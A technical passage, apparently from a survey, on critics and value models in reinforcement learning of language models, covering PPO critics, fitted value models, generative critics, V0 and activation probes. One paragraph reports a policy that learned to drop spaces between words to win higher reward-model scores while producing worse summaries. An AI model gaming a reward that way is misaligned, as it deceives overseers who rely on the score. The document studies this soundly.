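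The training code also gives a reward of −1 to any summary that runs past the length limit, because the reward model's score has no meaning without an end token. The average human-written summary scores zero on this scale, but finished summaries can score far below −1, and one by the imitating model scored −3.4. A policy about to write a summary that bad would get a higher reward by never finishing it, and an accurate critic would predict this.

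A critic does not learn about other training objectives that are left out of the reward. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI also trained the InstructGPT policies on ordinary text to preserve their earlier skills. OpenAI added this objective directly to the policy's update, not to the reward, so the critic was not trained to predict it.

Huang and colleagues published the models trained by imitation, the reward models and the policies for three model sizes and four random seeds. Their list of checkpoints doesn't include the critics, so anyone who wants to study a critic from these summarization runs would have to repeat the training with the published code. OpenAI released none of InstructGPT's networks.

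### Sorting a value by its source

The formula for $V(s_t)$ separates the information in a value according to where it came from.

| Part of the value | Source | What remains without the critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of a finished answer | Reward model | The reward model, if someone kept it |
| Fixed rewards, such as −1 for running too long | Training code | The code |
| Drift penalty | Policy and starting model | Token probabilities from both models |
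| Likelihood of each ending | Policy | The policy, which can write more endings |
| Forecast from an unfinished answer | Critic | Nothing that gives it directly |

Someone who has everything except the critic can still rebuild its forecast by resampling endings and averaging their totals, each of which is the reward model's score minus the penalty. If the totals have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, 256 endings give an average with a standard error of 0.1. This average estimates the value the critic was trained to predict, without the critic's own errors. Running the reward model on the unfinished text does not give this value, as the −7.04 in the example shows.

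A value combines several parts, so it is a poor guide to what people preferred. Suppose the critic outputs 2.0 for two prefixes. The policy would continue the first into a summary that scores 2.5, with a penalty of 0.5. It would continue the second into one that scores 6, with a penalty of 4, because the policy has moved far from the starting model on posts of that kind. The reward model scores the second summary much higher, but the critic's output is the same for both prefixes.

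The policy's behavior also changes during training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the critic, unlike the reward model, keeps learning after every batch so that it tracks the current policy. The critic at the end of training therefore reflects the final policy.

The critic also learns the reward model's mistakes. On validation data, Huang and colleagues' reward models, from smallest to largest, picked the summary that people preferred 63, 67 and 69 percent of the time. The smallest matched GPT-3.5's choices only about 40 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the largest. In the two runs with the smallest model and the large penalties, the policy began leaving out the spaces between words. Its total reward was higher than in the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred its summaries to human-written ones less than 20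 percent of the time.

A good critic from those runs would predict high reward for text without spaces. But a researcher could find the flaw more easily by giving the reward model the same summary with and without spaces. This requires only finished text, and the result doesn't depend on what the policy would write next.

With a verifiable reward, the scoring rule is a program that anyone can read, and there is no reward model for the critic to copy, so the critic learns about reward only from the outcomes of attempts. *T1* (2026), a recipe for training terminal agents, builds its critic as a second copy of the policy's architecture with a value head and trains it for a full pass over a set of tasks before the policy's first step.

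### Open-Reasoner-Zero and the repeated fraction

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes one of the few published attempts to see which kinds of text a critic gives lower values. The project trained Qwen2.5 base models on mathematics and general reasoning with PPO, and released the weights of both the policy and the critic. The critic was a separate network that started from the same base model with a random value head. The reward was 1 if the text between two answer markers matched the reference answer exactly, and 0 otherwise. There was no drift penalty, so the critic's output is a predicted chance of success.

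In an early version of the project's report, Hu, Han and colleagues (2025) coloured each token of one bad, repetitive answer by the critic's output. They took the pattern as a sign that the critic had learned credit assignment very well.

The later paper shows a similar pattern for a question about the expected number of neighbouring pairs with one red and one black card when a shuffled deck is dealt in a circle. The model correctly works out 52 × 26/51 = 1352/51, then repeats the fraction until the answer breaks off. The critic's values are higher for the coherent text than for the repetition.

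This is a correct prediction of reward, because the answer never reaches the markers and so earns nothing, even though its mathematics is correct. In this example, the critic followed what the program rewarded more closely than it followed correctness. But endless repetition is very easy to recognize and almost always leads to failure, so the example is weak evidence of whether the critic could recognize a subtle mistake.

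Hu and colleagues also compared advantages over a whole training run of the 7-billion-parameter model. They averaged the advantages that PPO gave to every token after the first notable repetition in an answer, then calculated what GRPO would have given the same tokens. PPO's average was lower in most training iterations, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the critic's ability to identify repetition.

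That explanation doesn't fit the training settings. Training used λ = 1, so the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's output, and a lower output gives a higher advantage. Suppose a failed answer, with a reward of 0, comes from a prompt with a value of 0.375, and the critic's output drops to 0.05 once the repetition begins. Before any rescaling, the repeated tokens get an advantage of −0.05 with the critic and −0.375 with the group mean. The further the critic's output drops when the repetition begins, the less PPO penalizes the repeated tokens.

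The lower average therefore probably has another cause. PPO rescaled its advantages over the whole batch, whereas GRPO rescales them within each group. This difference alone could change which average is lower. GRPO also gives an advantage of zero when every answer in a group fails, while PPO's advantage for those answers stays negative as long as the critic's output is above zero. A critic whose output depended only on the prompt would produce the same effect.

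The coloured answers are therefore better evidence about the critic than the comparison of advantages, although there are only a few. With the released weights, a researcher could measure the critic's output before and after repetition starts in thousands of answers, and compare the drop with resampled values.

### Critics whose output barely moves within an answer

The critic's only contribution to a value is its forecast from an unfinished answer, so it matters whether that forecast changes when it should. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) examined this in a PPO run that trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics. Values estimated by resampling sometimes changed sharply within one answer, while the critic's output stayed comparatively flat. The paper found this pattern at checkpoints throughout the run and calls it value flattening.

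One cause it proposes lies in the critic's loss. When the only reward comes at the end and λ = 1, all $T$ tokens of an answer have the same target $R$. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (V_t - R)^2 = (\bar V - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (V_t - \bar V)^2,$$

where $V_t$ is the critic's output at token $t$ and $\bar V$ its average over the answer. The second part grows whenever the output varies within the answer. With unlimited data this would do no harm, because the critic with the lowest expected loss still outputs the true value of every prefix. But a critic that hasn't yet learned which tokens matter can lower its loss by keeping its output level. The paper's other proposed cause is that neighbouring prefixes are almost identical, so they push the critic in similar directions and many of its updates are redundant.

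*Privy to the Foil* (2026) measured how well changes in a critic's output correlated with changes in the resampled value, by type of reasoning step. For an ordinary PPO critic, the correlation was near zero in both types the paper reports. For a critic with access to extra information, it was only about 0.2. Near the end of an answer, however, the ordinary critic correctly identified the better of two prefixes 78 percent of the time, against 94 percent for the critic with extra information. The ordinary critic was much better at separating promising attempts from poor ones than at identifying which step had made the difference.

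This makes it harder to infer a goal from a critic. If the critic responds weakly to everything within an answer, a value that stays level after a researcher inserts a cheat is very weak evidence. However, both papers studied verifiable rewards. Human-feedback critics may have responded more strongly to individual sentences, because they worked on shorter texts and started with a reward model's layers.

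### Looking for the feedback in the policy or the reward model

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, looked for traces of the reward in the policy itself. In one task, they used PPO to train small language models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. People had rated the words in a dictionary from −4 to +4, and the reward was the sum of these ratings over the whole text, divided by five and limited to between −10 and 10. The researchers therefore knew the true reward for every word. A word rated +3, for example, added 0.6.

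The researchers recorded the activations of the five layers that training had changed most and passed them through sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features. They compared sentences that differed in one word, such as "great", "okay" and "awful". They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" to measure positive feedback, and the negated distance between those for "awful" and "okay" to measure negative feedback. They then trained a probe to predict these signed distances from the activations and compared its predictions with the dictionary's ratings.

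A distance is never negative, so the minus sign came from the researchers. A probe that separates good words from bad ones may only have learned their labels. Separating mildly positive words from very positive ones would be more informative. Language models also represent sentiment before any reinforcement learning, so researchers need to make the same measurements on the original model before attributing a pattern to the feedback.

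Even a successful probe of this kind measures only how the policy responds to a word already in the text. After "That movie was", a critic would instead predict the total reward of whatever the policy is going to write, so the two results could differ even if both were accurate.

The reward model is a closer substitute for the critic because the critic learned from its scores. Marks and colleagues note that earlier work on interpreting reward functions mostly concerned conventional reinforcement learning. They cite Michaud and colleagues, who highlighted influential parts of the input and tested altered examples, and found that reward functions learned for Atari games and simple grid worlds often relied on incidental features of the environment. Researchers can test a language reward model similarly by changing one property of a finished answer, such as its length or politeness, and comparing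 the scores.

### Whether the critics were worth keeping

The critic adds little information about what human feedback rewarded if the reward model is available. The reward model gives the exact score for a finished answer, which the critic only approximates. The critic's output on an unfinished answer also depends on a penalty and on how the policy tends to continue the answer. The critic would be most useful if the reward model were lost, because its output near the end of an answer should still be close to the missing score, at least on text like the policy's own.

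The case for keeping critics as a record of how training went is stronger. When λ is below 1, the critic's errors change what the policy learns, and those errors don't appear in the reward model or the checking program. Yuan and colleagues, for example, saw answers become shorter during their runs. They reasoned that their checker was unlikely to favour any length, so the advantages had to be causing the shortening. They found the cause by plotting the critic's values and the advantages against token position.

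Someone with only the final policy and the checker would see that the model writes short answers even though the reward doesn't favor them. They might conclude that the model had developed a preference for brevity on its own. They could find a better explanation by examining the early critic.

This argument doesn't apply to critics used with λ = 1, as in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and *T1*, because their errors don't bias the update. The final critic may also no longer make the errors that mattered early in training, so a useful record needs copies from several points in the run. Storing them costs little compared with training. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of a critic the size of InstructGPT's takes 12 gigabytes.

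A researcher could find out how much a human-feedback critic recorded about the goal by repeating one of Huang and colleagues' smallest runs, which would take little compute. They could save the critic at regular intervals and compare its outputs with values rebuilt from the policy, the reward model and the penalty. If the two matched, the critic would only have removed the need for resampling. If they differed consistently on some kind of text, the researcher could then check whether the policy had moved in the direction of the error.

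## Fitting a value model to a frozen policy

A finished policy, a set of prompts and a checker are enough to produce the kind of data a critic learns from, even if the policy was trained without a critic. Resampling estimates the value of a prefix accurately but needs many continuations for each prefix. A fitted value model needs continuations only for training and can then score new text with little compute. It is also easier to train than a critic, because a frozen policy's values don't change during training.

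### From answers to training data

1. Choose the reward. The checker and length limit from the policy's own training show what that training rewarded. A stricter checker shows something closer to correctness.
2. Sample answers from the frozen policy, with the temperature and other settings that it will have in use.
3. Cut answers at random points and have the policy finish them again.
4. Label each prefix with the reward that followed, or with the average over several continuations.
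5. Set some prompts aside for testing, along with every answer to them.
6. Train a network to predict the label from the prefix.
7. On the prompts set aside, compare the network's predictions with resampled values.

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fitted a value model on a large scale to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. For each maths problem, they sampled a total of 14 answers from four models of the same family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each answer at four random points and had the 1.5B model finish it once from each. This gave 56 outcomes per problem, or about 2.5 million over 45,000 problems.

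The opening of an answer can come from any model, because the value of a prefix depends only on which model continues it. Openings from other models also make the value model more reliable on unfamiliar text, such as answers that a researcher has edited. However, the training loss has to skip the tokens before the 1.5B model takes over, because the final reward is a fair sample of that model's success only from the point where it writes everything that follows.

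The labels had three classes (correct, incorrect and cut off by the length limit), and the predicted probability of "correct" served as the value. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) instead fits the value to the reward by minimizing squared error.

Wang and colleagues also dropped the roughly 10 percent of problems on which all 56 attempts failed. This removes faulty problems and suits their purpose of guiding a search. If a value model's predictions will be read directly, its training data should keep problems that are hard but not faulty. Without them, the model never learns to recognize hopeless prompts and will tend to overestimate the chance of success on them.

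In step 4, each label can be a single outcome or an average of several. With a budget of 16,000 continuations, a researcher could label 16,000 prefixes once each or 1,000 prefixes with averages of 16. Both kinds of label are unbiased. Single outcomes are usually better for training, because they provide sixteen times as many prefixes and fitting the network averages out the noise. Averages are better for testing, because they show more accurately how far off individual predictions are.

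An uncut answer of 10,000 tokens yields 10,000 labeled prefixes, but they all share one outcome. The number of separate continuations therefore measures the dataset's size better than the number of tokens. Wang and colleagues averaged the loss within each continuation so that long ones didn't count for more.

### Testing calibration and ranking

A value model is calibrated if, among the prefixes to which it assigns 0.8, the policy succeeds 80 percent of the time. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes two common measures. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predictions and outcomes. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin.

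Brier score and calibration error can both mislead. Outcomes are random, so even a perfect value model has an expected Brier score of 0.234 on a prompt with a value of 0.375. A model that predicts the overall success rate for every prefix has a calibration error of zero, even though it can't distinguish one prefix from another.

A separate test should therefore compare prefixes of the same prompt, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did when they checked whether critics could pick the best of five next steps. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) applies this design to single tokens by appending each plausible next token to a fixed prefix and then sampling continuations. *TPPO* (2026) resamples values at fixed fractions of a single answer's length, which shows whether predicted rises and falls in value match real ones.

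Common faults leave different traces in these tests:

| Fault | How it shows |
| --- | --- |
| The same prompts in training and test data | Good test results, then poor ones on new prompts |
| A model that responds only to the prompt | Good calibration, but near-chance ranking of next steps |
| A higher temperature in fitting than in use | Usually predictions that are too low, most of all early in an answer |
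| A shorter length limit in fitting than in use | Predictions that are too low for long answers |
| A policy updated after fitting | Average predictions that drift away from average rewards |

The first fault can be severe. In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a conventional value model alongside three policies and measured its AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher value to a prompt the policy usually solves than to one it usually fails. Random guessing would score 0.5. The value model had mostly memorized which prompts were easy. Its AUC was between 0.83 and 0.90 when the test prompts could also appear in earlier training data, but between 0.51 and 0.56 on prompts it had never seen.

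Fitting a value model at a higher temperature than the one in use can make its predictions too low. Suppose an answer has 50 risky tokens left, and each has a 2 percent chance of ruining it at the fitting temperature but a 1 percent chance at the temperature in use. The true value in use is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61, but the model predicts 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. With five risky tokens left, the gap is smaller, with a true value of 0.95 and a prediction of 0.90. A high temperature can also help a policy that would otherwise repeat the same mistake, so the predictions may instead be too high.

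Values from before an update can still rank prompts. In the *V0* experiments, each prompt's success rate in the previous pass through the data ranked prompts with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.86. But using those old rates to predict which of two versions of the policy did better on the same prompt was correct only 37 to 43 percent of the time. Accuracy may have fallen below 50 percent because the rates were often the same for both versions.

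A quick check for drift is to sample one new answer to each of 400 unseen prompts and compare the average reward with the average prediction. The average reward has a standard error of at most 0.025. If the two averages differ by much more than that, the value model needs new data.

### Larger critics were not more accurate

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues tested how well conventional critics can fit a frozen policy. They froze Qwen3-8B-Base and trained critics with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on its answers to maths problems. Each critic processed a prefix once and predicted the final reward as a single number. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of training for each critic size, then repeated every setup with 10 random seeds. To test the critics, they took 14,190 prefixes from answers to 1,024 problems and sampled 16 continuations from each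 prefix.

The critics' errors were similar across sizes, but at each size they varied sharply from seed to seed. A researcher who fits only one value model therefore can't tell whether a poor result comes from the policy, the method or an unlucky seed.

Shan and colleagues then built critics that reason in text before giving a value. Such a generative critic reads the problem and the partial solution, looks for progress and mistakes, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the software divides by 10. Its prompt also states the policy's size and average success rate. The critic first imitated reasoning written by GPT-5, then trained by reinforcement learning with the reward

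$$1 - (r - \hat v)^2,$$

where $r$ is the policy's final reward and $\hat v$ the critic's prediction. This is a conventional critic's squared error turned into a reward.

Generative critics had lower errors than conventional ones at every size. Their errors fell as the models grew and varied much less between seeds. The mean squared errors below show what each stage of training contributed for the 8B critic, with and without the information about the policy.

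| Critic | Told about the policy | Not told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| After imitating GPT-5's reasoning | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.051 | 0.058 |

Reinforcement learning on the policy's outcomes did most of the work. A critic that skipped the imitation stage still reached 0.056.

An error of 0.051 is good for a trained critic but poor compared with resampling. It means the critic is typically off by about 0.2, and noise in the 16-continuation labels accounts for at most 0.016 of the 0.051. Even if every prefix had a value of 0.5, where resampling is noisiest, averaging about seven continuations would be as accurate as the critic. Fewer would be enough for values closer to 0 or 1. However, the critic generates only about 300 tokens per prefix, while seven continuations from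 the middle of a 1,000-token answer take about 3,500.

### Choosing the best of several next steps

Shan and colleagues also tested how well the critic ranks candidate next segments. They sampled eight candidates for each of 1,024 problems and estimated each candidate's value from 32 continuations. The table shows how often the critic scored the best candidate highest.

| Candidates | Chance | Conventional critic | Generative critic |
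| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

The chance level falls as the number of candidates grows. The conventional critic is ahead of chance by 0.10, 0.14 and 0.08, and the generative critic by 0.21, 0.24 and 0.21. The generative critic's lead is therefore about twice as large throughout, and there is little sign that either critic breaks down with more candidates, although the paper describes the conventional critic as falling quickly towards chance.

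These scores probably understate both critics' accuracy. A value near 0.5 estimated from 32 continuations has a standard error of 0.09, so the candidate with the highest estimate is often not the best one. Even so, the generative critic picked the wrong candidate from a pair 29 percent of the time, so a single comparison between two steps is weak evidence about either.

The generative critic's lead in accuracy over the conventional critic was larger on unfamiliar problems. Its error was 20 percent lower on problems like those in training, 39 percent lower on the easier MATH500 set, and 52 percent lower on the 2024 AIME. Both critics had smaller absolute errors on the AIME than on the training distribution, possibly because the policy rarely solved AIME problems, so a low value estimate was usually close to correct.

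### Whether complexity theory explains the difference

Shan and colleagues argue that conventional critics fail partly because a single pass through a network cannot compute the values they are supposed to learn. The argument has three steps:

- A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. These are functions that a circuit of fixed depth can compute, mostly in parallel.
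- Feng and Zhong constructed decision problems whose optimal values are as hard to compute as anything in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that P contains problems outside TC⁰, and if so, a single pass cannot compute all of these values.
- A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can solve every problem in P, provided it may write enough of them.

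The argument has some intuitive appeal for language models, because a policy may write thousands of tokens before it reaches an answer, each depending on the ones before, and a critic has to predict the result without generating those tokens.

But the theorem concerns exact values of the best possible policy on the hardest cases in a constructed family of problems, whereas a critic needs approximate values of one particular policy on ordinary maths problems. The theorem gives no reason to think a larger critic couldn't reduce its average error on ordinary problems. A generative critic is still subject to the limit in practice, since its 300 tokens can't reproduce a continuation of several thousand. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory assumes more reasoning than a real critic can do in practice.

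The sharp variation between seeds also suggests that many critics stopped short of what their architecture allows. If the architecture set the limit, well-trained critics should all end up near the same error. The conventional critics learned from at most about 205,000 answers, a twelfth of the number of continuations in Wang and colleagues' dataset. They also had to learn a new output layer, whereas the generative critic kept its pretrained one. A comparison with more data, and with a conventional critic trained by classification, would help separate these explanations.

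The experiment is better evidence for the method than for the theory. Leaving out either GPT-5's reasoning or the information about the policy raised the generative critic's error only slightly, so neither explains its advantage.

### A better critic in training, and its cost

To test whether a more accurate critic trains a better policy, Shan and colleagues used the generative critic in a PPO run that started from the same Qwen3-8B-Base, a method they call GenAC. After 200 steps, GenAC averaged 51.9 percent on six benchmarks. VC-PPO averaged 50.9 percent and GRPO 50.0, each over three runs, and RLOO scored 49.9 in one run.

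GenAC beat the best VC-PPO run by 0.7 points. Most of the lead came from the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC, and GenAC scored slightly below VC-PPO's average on three of the other four benchmarks. The result favours the generative critic, but GenAC was run only once, and a second run could change the size of the gap considerably. GenAC also used λ = 1, so the critic served only as a baseline. A run with some bootstrapping might gain more from accurate values.

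By the paper's count, each GenAC step takes 2.1 times as many arithmetic operations as a PPO step and 3.8 times as many as a GRPO step. Including the critic's pretraining, the whole run takes about 4.5 times as many operations as GRPO. VinePPO, which resamples values, would take about 7.8 times as many as GRPO by the same count. Scoring 10 segments per answer instead of 33 would reduce GenAC's operations per step to 2.4 times GRPO's, but Shan and colleagues calculated this figure without testing how scoring fewer segments would affect the policy.

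### Predicting success from a model's past results

Zhang, Yao and colleagues' value model, V0, estimates a policy's chance of solving a new prompt. Its inputs are that prompt and a list of 256 earlier prompts, each marked as a success or a failure for the policy. V0 doesn't need the policy's weights, and when the policy changes, the user replaces the list instead of refitting the model.

A frozen embedding model turns each prompt into a vector. A small trained adapter converts the vector into about 1,000 features, which serve as the columns of a table. TabPFN, a network other researchers pretrained to make predictions from small tables, then compares the new prompt with the 256 old ones.

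Training such a model has a pitfall. The list reveals how strong the policy is overall, so the model can reduce its loss by predicting high values for strong policies and low values for weak ones, without considering the new prompt. Zhang, Yao and colleagues therefore added a second loss, which compares a solved and an unsolved prompt for the same policy:

$$-\log \sigma\left(s(x_{\text{solved}}, C) - s(x_{\text{unsolved}}, C)\right).$$

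Here $C$ is the list of past results and $s$ is the model's score before conversion to a probability. Any constant the model adds to every score for that policy cancels in the subtraction, so only differences in score between prompts can reduce this loss.

The training data came from about 247 saved versions of each of three policies during GRPO training. On prompts outside that data, V0 had an AUC of 0.69 to 0.71, compared with 0.51 to 0.56 for the conventional value model. V0's AUC rose to between 0.88 and 0.91 when test prompts could also appear in the training data. On new prompts, V0 correctly picked the better of two versions of a policy 80 to 90 percent of the time.

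V0 needs a long list. In a separate test, its AUC was 0.54 with 32 past results, 0.59 with 128, 0.71 with 256 and 0.73 with 512. Its probabilities are also imprecise. The mean squared error on new prompts was between 0.14 and 0.17, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.4, while a constant prediction of 0.5 can't have an error above 0.25. (Some errors reported for simpler methods exceed 0.7, which is hard to reconcile with a scale from 0 to 1, so the AUC is the safer measure.)

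Predictions with an AUC of 0.7 can still be useful for planning. Zhang, Yao and colleagues used V0's predictions to decide how many answers to sample for each prompt during GRPO training. The policy scored 50.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 41.0 for ordinary GRPO and 44.6 when success rates from the previous pass guided the allocation. V0's gains over that simpler method were smaller on three other benchmarks, and the simpler method did slightly better on MATH500.

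### Combining a prediction with a few fresh answers

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, combine V0's prediction with the average reward of a small group. Rewards are +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If $V$ is the prediction on that scale and $\bar v$ the average of $k$ answers, the baseline is

$$w\,\bar v + (1-w)\,V, \qquad w = \frac{D}{D + 1/k}, \qquad D = \max\left(0,\ (\bar v - V)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

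The term $1/k$ is the largest variance that an average of $k$ such rewards can have. If the group average differs from the prediction by no more than this noise could explain, $w$ is zero and the method uses the prediction alone. As the difference grows beyond that, the method gives more weight to the group average.

Suppose V0 predicts a success rate of 0.375, so $V = -0.25$. If one of four answers is correct, $\bar v = -0.5$. The squared difference is 0.0625, which is below the limit of 0.25, so the baseline stays at −0.25. If all four are correct, the squared difference is 1.56 and $w$ is 0.84, so the baseline rises to 0.80. The method then samples more answers, up to about 16, because the prediction appears to be wrong.

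With fixed groups of four or eight answers, this baseline trained better policies than GRPO did with groups of 16, at the same total number of answers per step. Groups of one or two failed because a single unlucky answer moves the average enough to make the method reject a good prediction. The full method, with groups that start at four and grow when needed, improved accuracy by more than 10 percent over GRPO and DAPO, according to the paper.

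The baseline includes the answer's own reward, so it breaks the independence condition for an unbiased update, and the paper's bound on the baseline's bias is loose at $k = 4$ (0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1). The predictions may also have been better than they would be for a new model on new problems. The policy in these experiments was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and V0's training data included earlier runs of the same model. The problem set was also the one used for the original V0.

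V0 and V0.5 estimate values only for whole prompts. They can replace a group mean, but they can't show where an answer went wrong.

### Whose value a model predicts

Zhang, Yao and colleagues illustrate how value depends on the policy with a problem that asks for the smallest distance, rounded to a whole number, from $1+i$ to a complex number $z$ for which $z - 4/z$ is purely imaginary. A 1.5B model and a 4B model begin almost identically, deriving that $z$ lies either on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2. The 4B model then identifies $1+i$ as inside the circle and subtracts its distance to the centre from the radius, giving $2 - \sqrt 2 \approx 0.59$. The 1.5B model switches to trigonometry and fails to solve the problem.

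The mathematics is correct in both answers up to that point, but the prefix is worth much more to the 4B model. A value model that is given only the text has to predict the same value for both policies. A value model can learn which policy it is predicting from that policy's outcomes in training, from a description in its prompt, or from a list of past results.

This also explains why a strong judge of mathematics can be a poor value model. GPT-5 may correctly identify a step as valid but fail to predict whether a particular 8B model can finish the solution. Process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, have a similar weakness. Park and colleagues found that two of them overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker models and for problems harder than those in their training data. To address this, they resampled outcomes from the model of interest and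 refit only the output layer, a starting point that takes less compute than training a new value model.

The same caution applies to a value model borrowed from another project. Wang and colleagues' model predicts whether the 1.5B policy would finish correctly, even when a 32B model wrote the prefix. Its values would usually be too low for a 32B policy, though they might still rank prefixes usefully.

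A fitted value model learns from the policy's outcomes, not from its internal computations. If the predicted value falls after the policy drops a minus sign, the policy probably fails from that point most of the time, but its internal computations may contain no indication of the error.

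## Reading value estimates from the policy's own activations

A probe estimates value from the policy's activations, whereas a fitted value model can work from text alone. As the policy processes text, each layer produces a hidden state for every token. This is a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, that later layers use to choose the next token. If some combination of those numbers rises and falls with the policy's chance of success, a researcher can get a value estimate with little extra computation, because the policy computes the numbers anyway. Finding out whether the policy itself uses that combination is much harder.

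### Fitting a probe before, during or after an answer

The researcher samples answers from the policy, scores them with the checker, and records the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and position. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of its coordinates. Ridge regression, a common way of fitting one, picks the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \left(w \cdot h_i + c - y_i\right)^2 + \alpha\,\|w\|^2,$$

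where $y_i$ is the label, such as a reward or a success rate. The second term discourages large weights, which matters because there are often about as many coordinates as examples.

What a probe estimates depends on the token where it reads the activations. At the last token of the prompt, it estimates the prompt's value. Partway through an answer, with resampled values or final rewards as labels, it estimates the value of a prefix. At the last token of a finished answer, the outcome is already settled, so a successful probe classifies answers as correct or incorrect, which is easier than predicting the outcome in advance.

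Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, fitted probes at the end of the prompt and at the end of the answer. The probes at the end of the prompt had AUCs between 0.59 and 0.73 (0.5 is chance) for four models on two benchmarks. At the end of the answer, the AUC mostly stayed above 0.8 on another benchmark.

### Controls for a probe

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the policy. For example, long questions tend to be hard, and a hidden state contains information about length. Comparing the probe with a predictor that receives only the text shows how much of the probe's score requires activations. Xu and colleagues tested question length as such a predictor. It averaged an AUC of 0.62, against 0.67 for their probe, and it beat the probe on both benchmarks for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

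The probe's lead is also uncertain. Its score comes from whichever amount of pruning (explained below) worked best, which favours it somewhat. The experiment's settings suggest that the test set was a fifth of the 500 problems in MATH500. With 100 problems, a single AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.06. A small language model trained on the same questions and labels would be a more demanding text-only control.

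As with a fitted value model, the test prompts must be new, because the probe may have memorized which training prompts are easy. Mixing domains can also inflate the score. Suppose a policy solves 80 percent of maths problems and 30 percent of coding problems. On an even mixture, a probe that only distinguishes maths from code has an AUC of 0.75, though it can't rank two maths problems. Scoring each domain separately avoids this, and testing on a domain left out of training shows whether the probe generalizes across domains. Xu and colleagues trained a probe on MATH500 that had an AUC of 0.69 on GSM8K, compared with 0.66 for question length, but both datasets are mathematics.

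To detect leaks, the researcher can randomly reassign the labels among prompts and fit the probe again. With enough coordinates, even a linear probe can fit random labels on its training data, but its AUC on new prompts should fall to about 0.5. A higher score means that information about the test prompts has reached the training set. All answers to one prompt should keep the same shuffled label, because shuffling them individually would hide this kind of leak.

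A researcher can also fit the probe to a different model's activations while keeping the original policy's success rates as labels. If that works equally well, the probe has probably detected how hard problems are in general.

### How POISE gets a baseline from activations

Choi and colleagues use a probe to supply the baseline during training, in a method called POISE (Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation). For each prompt and answer, the probe receives the average hidden state over the last few tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning. It also receives three averages of the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spread its probability over possible next tokens. For Qwen3-4B, the hidden states come from layer 19 and are averaged over ten tokens, which gives the probe 5,123 numbers in total. The probe is a ridge regression, and replacing it with networks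 of up to nine layers did not improve the correlation with the success rate.

The label for each answer is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, which RLOO uses as its baseline. Leaving out the answer's own reward prevents the probe from learning to grade the answer. The probe has to use the answer as evidence about the prompt. For example, an answer full of uncertain choices may indicate that other attempts would also fail. The probe therefore estimates the prompt's value, even though its input includes a whole answer, and it can't show where that answer went wrong.

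An answer's baseline must be independent of that answer, so the probe can't compute it from the answer's own activations. POISE therefore samples two answers to each prompt and computes each one's baseline from the activations of the other. Suppose the probe estimates 0.45 from the activations of a correct answer and 0.30 from those of a wrong one. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and the wrong one gets 0 − 0.45 = −0.45.

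If each answer's baseline came from that answer itself, the correct answer's advantage would shrink to 0.55 and the wrong one's penalty to 0.30. Answers that looked likely to succeed would get less credit for succeeding. When Choi and colleagues tried this in a mathematics run with Qwen3-4B, the policy averaged 40.7 percent on seven competitions, compared with 50.1 percent for the full method and 25.8 percent before training.

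During training, the label is the other answer's reward. This label is very noisy, so the probe learns from a buffer of recent answers as well as the current batch. Every 40 steps, Choi and colleagues compared the probe's estimates with success rates from eight fresh answers per prompt. The probe's accuracy held steady as the policy improved.

### Comparing the probe with a critic

Before using the probe in training, Choi and colleagues compared it with a separately trained critic as large as the policy. They fitted both to 4,096 examples for each of five datasets, covering mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. They then tested how well each predicted the success rate in eight answers to new prompts. They lacked the memory to train the full critic for GPT-OSS-120B, so they trained only a small set of added weights. The table shows their results averaged over the five datasets.

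| Policy | Mean absolute error, critic | Mean absolute error, probe | Correlation, critic | Correlation, probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The probe had lower error in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and higher correlation in 18. Some of the remaining error is noise in the test, because when the true value is 0.5, even a perfect prediction would miss the mean of eight answers by 0.14 on average.

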